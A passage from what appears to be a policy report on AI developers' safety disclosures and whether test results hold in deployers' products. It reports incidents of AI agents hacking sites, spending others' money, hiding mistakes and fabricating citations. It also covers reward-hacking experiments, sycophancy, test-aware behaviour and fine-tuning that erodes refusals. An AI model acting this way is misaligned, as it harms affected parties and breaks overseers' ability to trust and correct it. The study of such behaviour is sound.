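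The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The ten companies other than IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged just under 30. The table gives each company's total score and the share of points it earned in the three areas closest to safety.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Safeguards for firms and users |
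|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
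| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

These disclosures are mostly voluntary. Wan and colleagues finished scoring before the EU could fine anyone, and they don't think the Code of Practice had affected how much companies published. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December, so the latest scores describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

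The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but changes to the companies and questions explain part of the 2025 fall. Four of the 13 companies were new to the Index, and all four scored badly. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell from an average of about 55 to 49. Wan and colleagues had also made the test harder, adding 55 new questions and leaving only nine unchanged. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025. However, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

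### Where customers seem to get results

The average score for safeguards offered to firms and users was 75%, the best evidence in the Index for the contract view, and seven companies earned every point. But the five questions here mostly cover whether the developer supplies or recommends defences against attacks and whether it publishes advice on responsible use, so a developer can earn all five points without revealing how often its model makes errors.

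The averages were 32% for risks and 37% for safeguards in the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results when they released the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues explain that capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk results could encourage lawsuits.

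The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) scored much higher, averaging 68 against about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. We would expect this if business customers demanded documentation and got it. But the group is small, and Amazon scored 39, below the overall average. One company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a firm focused on business customers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those customers were demanding it.

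A benefits firm is more likely to rent a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which scored between 35 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little reward for standing out. IBM's score shows that a company can publish far more and stay in business, although IBM has less to fear from rivals copying a frontier model.

Trade secrets explain only part of what developers withhold. Google gave reasons for withholding some answers, which concerned training data, computing power, model architecture, environmental figures, costs, distribution channels and effects on society. None of those reasons justifies withholding a model's failure rate.

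All 13 companies publish a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring versions. In 2024 Amazon promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it disclosed no such procedure for its Nova models, though its Bedrock service still labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. A benefits firm that built on Nova could check that label but would have no promise of notice.

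### A point for every answer

A deployer can't use a transparency score to judge whether a disclosure is true, because the scorers judged whether each answer was specific enough to earn its point and did not rerun the company's tests. Anthropic had the highest score of the leading American labs, but METR's reviewers later lowered their opinion of its monitoring after reading examples the company had left out of a public report.

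The scorers rejected vague answers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives a score of zero to a passage from the o3 system card that attributes the training data to public information, partners, users and trainers. But a company could sometimes earn a point by explaining that it lacked the information and naming the organisation that had it.

The usefulness of these disclosures is harder to score. IBM published its Granite model's results on a test called ATTAQ, including 0.86 for violence and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher scores are better. These figures are precise and can be compared with other models' scores on the same test, but a benefits firm can't use them to find out how often Granite would invent a filing deadline.

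Every question also counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk results. Google and Amazon finished two points apart, but Google answered ten questions that Amazon didn't, and Amazon answered eight that Google didn't. A deployer would learn more from the answers to the dozen or so questions it cares about than from the total score.

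### Five hundred model cards on Hugging Face

On 11 January 2026, Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and counted the safety-related words in their model cards, using categories from NIST, the American standards agency.

| Found with the model | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
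| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Information security was the most common safety topic, with at least one keyword in the documents for 288 models. Weapons-related risks (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) came up for 256 models and harmful bias for 183.

Keyword counting is a weak measure of documentation because it counts both "We have not tested this model for bias" and a page reporting a bias test on 10,000 answers. It would also have counted the useless entries in the sample document for the benefits assistant. The 75.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of models with useful safety information. Given the vague warnings that Chae and colleagues object to, the true share may be far lower.

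The figure for use policies may be too low. The count excluded Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%, but a policy that the card doesn't mention is easy to miss.

The survey concluded that popularity and documentation are unrelated because downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the same keyword counts. This is limited evidence against the idea that market pressure improves documentation. Every model in the sample was already popular, so the study doesn't show whether little-used models have less detailed model cards. Downloads also aren't purchases, and a noisy measure of documentation would hide a modest relationship.

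Model cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords and Qwen's contained few. Yet Qwen supplied nearly one in five of the most popular models, so thin documentation evidently hasn't driven its users away.

Developers who release a model's files don't necessarily disclose anything else about it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

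### Three system cards

The leading developers publish longer documents than most on Hugging Face. The table compares what the Index's scorers found for three 2025 models, based on the companies' cards and their other disclosures.

| Disclosure | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-test results, published at release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names of outside evaluators hired to test for risks | Yes | Yes | No |
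| Which safeguard addresses which risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measured effect of the safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | No | No | No |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | No | No | No |

The last two rows matter to a deployer that wants to check the results. If the model trained on some of the test questions, its score will be higher than it would be on new ones. Without the prompts, nobody outside the developer can repeat the test.

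Some entries in these cards are still useful. OpenAI's card reported that o3 invented answers to 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. The benefits firm can't tell from this how often o3 would invent a deadline, but it is a good reason to make an assistant built on o3 quote from official documents instead of answering from memory.

Anthropic's card for Claude 4 covered hidden instructions, which directly threaten an assistant that reads payslips. In about 600 scenarios, the larger version, Claude Opus 4, resisted 71% of attacks on its own and 89% with extra safeguards. Even with the safeguards, roughly one attack in nine succeeded, so the firm should make the applicant confirm every submission. It would also have to ask whether the extra safeguards protect customers who call the API directly.

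Google reported in its model card that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than its predecessor on a text safety test. Without the underlying failure rate, a deployer can't tell whether a small problem got slightly worse or the problem is large.

Anthropic's 2026 cards contain something closer to a record of failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from them, 13 involving Claude Mythos Preview, seven involving Opus 4.7 and one involving Opus 4.6. It includes three more from an OpenAI blog post. The difference is little evidence of which company's models behave better, because a developer that publishes more incidents will appear to have more of them. METR believes that most of the public cases it collected happened in real use, but notes that the public descriptions often contain very little detail. The newest cards are not purely voluntary, since California's SB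 53 has required transparency reports since January.

### How quickly developers reported trouble in 2026

Incidents test voluntary disclosure more severely than model cards do, because the company has something embarrassing to report and usually knows it first.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When outsiders heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face immediately and told the public the next day |
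| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September | September, after outside researchers had published the evidence |
| An OpenAI model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | Unclear | The Australian government heard in September |
| Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | July | Unclear | About two months later, according to the police |

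The Hugging Face notice was quick, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble beforehand. OpenAI didn't publish the wiki takeover, in which agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to somebody else's website. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated Hugging Face as a security breach, for which it had a standard procedure, but hadn't published the wiki case because it regarded it as misalignment similar to cases it had already described.

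OpenAI also blamed the lack of an agreed standard for reporting such behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the whole industry in June 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's SB 53 covers only critical safety incidents. In the EU, developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fall under security breaches or serious harm, the two categories for which the EU's code sets deadlines.

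On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework with its first six cases. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI can still withhold cases.

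In early October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more cases of rogue AI models, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October, 19 cases were public. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

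Much of the delay therefore came before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. OpenAI took over two months to learn of the wallet payment, then up to six weeks to make it public. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident, such as New York's 72 hours, would shorten only the second delay. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations, which should help it discover incidents sooner. The latest case on its list happened on 6 October and was public within ten days.

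Anthropic's report of 9 October described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, during evaluations and in the company's own work. One was the Philadelphia tip. As with the Medicare breach, the people running the affected site were the ones who waited for news.

### Whether customers heard

These notices went to the organisations affected, to regulators and to the public. OpenAI's September statement mentions Hugging Face, other affected parties and dozens of government agencies, but not the businesses that build on its models. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic warned those customers separately about these incidents, although either company may have done so privately. A small firm might not have learned much by asking. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company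 had refused to answer.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because many of the incidents happened during training or testing, and some involved models that customers could not use. The owner of a hijacked website also has a stronger claim to be told than a firm whose chatbot is working normally.

But some of the cases would interest a deployer. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers later used, OpenAI found notes in which the model told its future self to hide mistakes and to be "transparent only if asked". The wallet case involved a model from the same family, which reasoned that it could use the money because the details were public. Another model invented a web citation because its instructions required one. OpenAI traced the earliest example of that behaviour to October 2025, eleven months before it published the case.

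A benefits firm that read these reports could act on them without waiting for a new model. It could remove any password the assistant doesn't need, check every citation against the official rules, and keep its own record of what the assistant does instead of relying on the assistant's account. But it couldn't learn from the reports whether the version it uses still behaves this way, or how often.

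OpenAI publishes the cases on a web page, so the firm has to know that the page exists and keep checking it. A notice sent only to customers whose products can browse the web or submit forms would reach the firms most exposed. Sending all 19 reports to every customer would work less well, because most have nothing to do with welfare benefits and people would soon stop reading them. OpenAI already knows which API customers use its own web-search tool, though it may not know which have connected the model to their own tools.

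## Whether a developer's test results hold in a deployer's product

A notice that reaches the right firm helps only if it describes how the model will behave in that firm's product. The figures in a developer's safety documentation all come from tests the developer set up, and the product will differ from those tests. The deployer adds its own instructions and tools, and it may train the model further or buy a version that someone else has trained further. Other models may feed the model text or check its work, and the developer keeps releasing new versions. If test results rarely hold after these changes, opponents of a duty to disclose have a good argument, because developers would be paying to publish numbers that mislead their customers.

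### Instructions and tools

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses a harmful request in conversation. A firm that gives the model tools also has to worry about what it does with them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models as assistants in six regulated fields, including finance and employment. The models had mock tools, some of which opened sensitive records, and most of the requests were ones a model should refuse.

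Each request ran under three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes. One was neutral, one told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one urged it to call tools first and use all of them. The table gives the percentage of runs on improper requests in which the model attempted no forbidden action.

| Model | Neutral | Told to verify first | Urged to use tools |
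|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 came second when the prompt told it to verify and fifth when the prompt urged it to use tools, so even the ranking depended on a few sentences that the deployer controls. Claude's lead would also shrink in a form-filling product, because it was safe by default in the 74% of its neutral runs where it used no tool. In runs where the models called a tool, each of the six avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time.

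A written refusal was poor evidence that the model had acted safely. Under the prompt that urged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden action in 211 of those runs. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five open models on matched harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The model with the lowest rate seldom called a tool, but every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

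These experiments involved people with bad intentions, whereas the benefits firm's users mostly want help with a form. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is closer to their situation, although it is about a robot in a laboratory or kitchen. The instructions were harmless, and the danger came from the surroundings. In one task, a colleague asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, and the records show that one item is a Salmonella culture. Alt gave six models the same facts in several forms, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm.

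On average, unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. The three open-weight models accounted for the rise, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable change. The chat results therefore carried over for half the models, but nobody could have told which half from chat alone, because DeepSeek looked as safe there as the GPT models. A benefits assistant also has to notice problems in a file that its user hasn't mentioned, such as someone else's payslip.

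The software around a model can change the question before the model sees it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 tests on six models, comparing direct questions with three common ways of organising an agent's work. Two of the three ways changed average safety by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task into pieces for separate calls and then merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. The splitting step had usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so in most calls the model was answering a different question. A firm that cuts a long case file into pieces could lose a relevant page in a similar way.

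Some safeguards are outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned perfect safety scores entirely because filters on the developers' APIs blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 67.0 for safety against misuse with a system message that the developer's service adds automatically, and 55.4 without it. A customer who reaches a model through a different host, or replaces the system message, might not get the safeguard, and the published score might not apply to their product.

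### Further training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though less severely. The second result matters more to honest firms, which would have no reason to expect it.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless, general-purpose datasets. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Every fine-tuned model complied with more of their 440 unsafe requests than it had before fine-tuning. One model could comply with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, so testing one fine-tuned model doesn't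 even show how another trained the same way will behave.

A firm that checks only whether fine-tuning has improved its product could miss that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

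In 2025 researchers found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to coding, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., *Nature*, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time.

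Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the rate of misaligned answers was only 6% on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It came late in training, so they could avoid it by stopping early, while keeping on average 93% of what the model had learned about the task. A benefits firm wouldn't train a model on insecure code, but it could still apply this finding by saving several versions during training and testing each one.

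Evidence from medical models gives little support for a general rule about how fine-tuning affects safety. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a measure of unsafe answers rose from 1.6 to 61.2 for a Llama model with UltraMedical fine-tuning, but only to 4.8 for another medical version of the same model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found instead that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other families of medical models became less safe. The two papers used different tests and may have used different UltraMedical models.

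Whether a fine-tuned model appears safe can depend on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and found that safety generally fell early in training and then recovered. Some models that had learned to give one-word answers replied to dangerous questions with a single character. The automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although they were meaningless rather than dangerous.

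Most of these experiments used small open models, the kind a small firm can afford to train, so they are weaker evidence about the largest models that developers fine-tune for customers on their own servers. Still, they show that a developer can't vouch for a model after someone else has trained it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that developers are unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification, and that firms that modify a model may unknowingly weaken a safeguard.

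But a developer can foresee that customers will need to repeat its tests, and it can give them the questions and the marking method. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the product will serve, including any that were absent from the new training data, and having a native speaker read a sample of the answers. If our benefits firm fine-tuned its assistant on English case notes, it would still have to test the assistant in Spanish.

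### Several models working together

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, provides the best evidence on how models influence one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in advance, in which AI agents wrote programs to solve problems. The automatic tests for these problems contained one wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

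Vaid found that 7% of agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, with a label showing whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

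Some of the effect came from a single sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, who had seen no one else's work, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Other models reacted differently to one accepted cheat in the record. GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of runs, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with a teammate's accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. That doesn't make Claude models a safe choice in every team, because Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026), using a different set-up, found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

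Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the record carried no label, and 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted.

This evidence is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. The effect also faded on new problems. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the predecessor had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

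Something similar could happen in a benefits product. One agent guesses an applicant's income, the government website accepts the form because every box is full, and the log records a success. Another agent reading the log might conclude that guessing is allowed. Nobody has tested this, but a firm could cheaply avoid the risk by marking a form as successful in the log only after a person has checked the answers.

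A log of past decisions can change a model's behaviour even when the model isn't part of a team. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a short history of three harmful decisions and asked them to pick the next step from two safe and two harmful options. Under a neutral prompt, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful option. When the prompt included one more sentence asking for consistency with past behaviour, they chose one in 91% to 98% of cases. The same sentence led to few harmful choices when the history was safe. The test was artificial, with fixed options and the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. But a deployer might well add such a sentence to keep its product's answers uniform, and a developer that tested the model without a history would miss the problem.

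Adding agents doesn't always make a system less safe. In Gringras's study, one of the two arrangements that barely changed average safety used multiple agents. A developer would therefore give deployers a more useful warning by describing what agents read from one another, such as a shared record that labels work as accepted, than by telling them to be careful with teams of agents.

### New versions and the GPT-4o episode

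In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Other researchers objected that the second result didn't show GPT-4 had become worse at programming, because the June version had simply started wrapping its code in formatting marks. That is a fair point about ability, but a product that ran the code automatically would still have broken. OpenAI had announced on 13 June that its undated model names would switch to the new versions on 27 June, so a firm using the name "gpt-4" had two weeks to discover the change.

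A more recent comparison, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), found that newer models in some families were safer than their predecessors when acting as agents. The size of the improvement varied by family, so deployers still have reason to be cautious.

The best-known bad update is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Within days, people were posting examples of sycophancy, in which the model praised terrible ideas and agreed with whatever they told it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

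OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in posts on 29 April and 2 May. Before release it had run automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests for serious harms, and a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test and trial results looked good. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it concluded had probably weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy back.

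So the test results could all have been accurate without revealing the model's sycophancy to a deployer. If a user of a benefits assistant writes, "I don't need to mention my weekend job, do I?", a sycophantic model might agree, and the user could end up having to repay benefits. A list of what the developer hadn't tested would have helped the deployer more here than any of the scores.

Customers learned of the problem mainly from using the product. On the day of the release, Sam Altman had posted that the update improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

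### Fixed versions and change notices

Businesses could avoid such an update by specifying a dated version of the model in their software. OpenAI's API offered dated versions of GPT-4o, along with a model name that always referred to whichever version ChatGPT was using. A firm on a dated version keeps the model it tested, so its old results remain useful as long as its own instructions and tools stay the same.

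A fixed version has drawbacks too. It keeps its old faults, including any weakness to hidden instructions that the developer has since reduced. The filters around the model may also change while its dated name stays the same. Customers have to trust the developer's word that nothing has changed, since Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that gave outsiders a way to check.

Developers also retire old versions, because keeping one running takes up computers that could serve the new one. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice, or about eight and a half weeks, before retiring a publicly released model. If the benefits firm repeated its search for rare failures, one person would need more than six of those weeks to check 3,000 conversations, leaving little time to fix anything. A bank could assign ten people to the checking, but a small firm would probably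 benefit more from a longer overlap between versions than from longer notice.

The sample notice for the benefits assistant gave a date, a period when both versions would be available, and results for both, including one that got worse. A developer could also promise to describe any change to its filters, to the instructions it adds, or to the format of the answers, which can break software even when the content is better.

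A developer that gives notice of a change can't promise that a customer's product will behave as before, because it hasn't seen the product. It also can't always give notice in advance. When OpenAI altered GPT-4o's instructions on 27 April, waiting 60 days would have delayed an urgent fix. For urgent repairs, a developer could promise to tell customers the same day, so that a firm whose assistant suddenly behaves differently knows the change may be the cause.

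### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test. Alt therefore gave the robot one or two ordinary jobs before each dangerous one. Even then, in 14% of the hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test.

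A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes how the model behaves. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on models that sometimes took covert actions against their instructions. They found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced such actions and that lack of awareness increased them. Also in 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented the idea of a test, and saw some increase in bad behaviour.

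The possible error depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model fails in a share *f* of test runs, suspects a test in a share *s* of them, and never fails when it suspects one. Its failure rate when it does not suspect a test is then *f*/(1 − *s*). If *s* is 14%, a reported failure rate of 10% becomes 11.6%, a minor difference. If *s* is 80%, a reported rate of 2% becomes 10%. The true *s* may be higher than the measured one, because a model could suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. A developer could therefore report, next to each safety result, how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test.

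This problem probably affects the benefits firm's main worries less than it affects tests of deception or sabotage. A question about a filing deadline looks the same in a test as in real use. Deployers also have real conversations, which developers lack, and these make more convincing test material once a firm has removed personal details and obtained permission to use them.

### Which results a deployer can reuse

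An overall safety score is the test result least likely to hold in a deployer's product. Gringras estimated how reliably a single score would rank the six models if similar tests replaced the ones used. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.879, so the score might be almost useless or quite reliable. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open answers also shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points.

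A single score also doesn't show which kinds of failure it counts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways, and replaces the rate with a profile of eight behaviours. A benefits firm might accept a model that is sometimes rude but not one that deceives applicants, and it couldn't distinguish the two from the misalignment rate alone.

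Information about the conditions in which a model fails carries over to a deployer's product better than an overall failure rate, because the overall rate depends on the mix of cases. It is a weighted average, *r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the failure rate in each kind of case and *w*ᵢ is the share of cases of that kind. In the sample document for the benefits assistant, the model guessed in 58 of 500 forms with a missing answer, or 11.6%. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of complete forms, and one form in ten in the developer's test is incomplete. The overall rate is then 2.1%. If half of the firm's users leave something out and the rate for each kind of form stays the same, the overall rate in its product is 6.3%, about three times as high.

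A firm that receives only the 2.1% can't work this out. If it has the two separate rates, it can weight them by its own share of incomplete forms. The answer will still be wrong if the firm's instructions or tools have changed the rates, as they did for all six models in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment. But the firm will know to test incomplete forms, which is useful even if its own rate turns out to be 4% or 20%.

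The firm then needs the developer's test method to measure its own rates, and repeating a test can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in API fees for all their runs, because software could check for forbidden actions without a person reading the answers. Judging a model's advice about food aid costs far more, because someone who knows the rules has to read it.

To keep later models from being trained on the shared questions, developers could withhold some or give customers the method for writing new ones. AIR-BENCH Live already generates new prompts automatically as governments add to their laws, and it needs far less human review than the original version did.

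It helps a deployer to know that a model has changed, even when the developer's figures for the change don't apply to the deployer's product. On one set of questions in Gringras's study, the same way of splitting up tasks made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. So if a developer reports that its new version guesses less often on forms, a firm should run the form test again before switching rather than assume that its own assistant will improve.

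## Microsoft's compelled protocol documentation in the United States

A deployer can repeat a developer's test only if the developer has described it fully and correctly. The longest attempt by a court to compel accurate technical documents came out of the American case against Microsoft, which led to an order in 2002. Microsoft supplied the first documents that year and was still correcting them in 2009. The two sides reported regularly to the judge, so the record shows how many people Microsoft assigned to the work, how many defects the checkers found and how many firms used the documents.

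### A duty that went beyond the offence

In 1998 the American government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. In 2001 an appeals court upheld part of their case, holding that Microsoft had illegally obstructed Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java technologies, either of which might have become a base for programs that ran on any operating system. The court threw out an order to split the company and sent the case to a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, to choose another remedy. The federal government and some of the states settled, while the other states sought stronger remedies. In November 2002 Kollar-Kotelly entered nearly identical judgments for both groups.

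Most of those terms banned things Microsoft had done, but Section III.E required it to share information. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008), Microsoft had to license certain communications protocols to other firms on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". The duty covered every protocol that Windows on an ordinary PC used to communicate "natively" (without any added program) with Microsoft's server software. When an office worker logs on, for example, the PC and the server exchange messages to check the password and find the worker's files. A rival that knew the rules for those messages could build a server that Windows PCs would treat like one of Microsoft's. The judge hoped that more programs would then run on rival servers, making the choice of PC operating system less important.

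Nobody had proved that Microsoft had misused these protocols. Many in the industry had long suspected it of rigging its interfaces against competitors, but the government's complaint did not include that charge. Page and Childers argue in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007) that courts do better when they forbid specific conduct than when they impose duties to help rivals, because judges are generalists who can't monitor a fast-moving market. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the whole remedy but acknowledged that it is hard to write a forward-looking rule about conduct that hasn't broken the law.

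According to *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009), Microsoft had also never formally documented the protocols, even internally. The rules existed only in the Windows source code, and Microsoft had to work them out from there.

### The first 5,000 pages

Microsoft began offering licences in August 2002. It had identified more than 100 protocols, and about ten technical writers had described them in some 5,000 pages over nine months. Each writer averaged roughly 55 pages a month on a subject that nobody had written up before.

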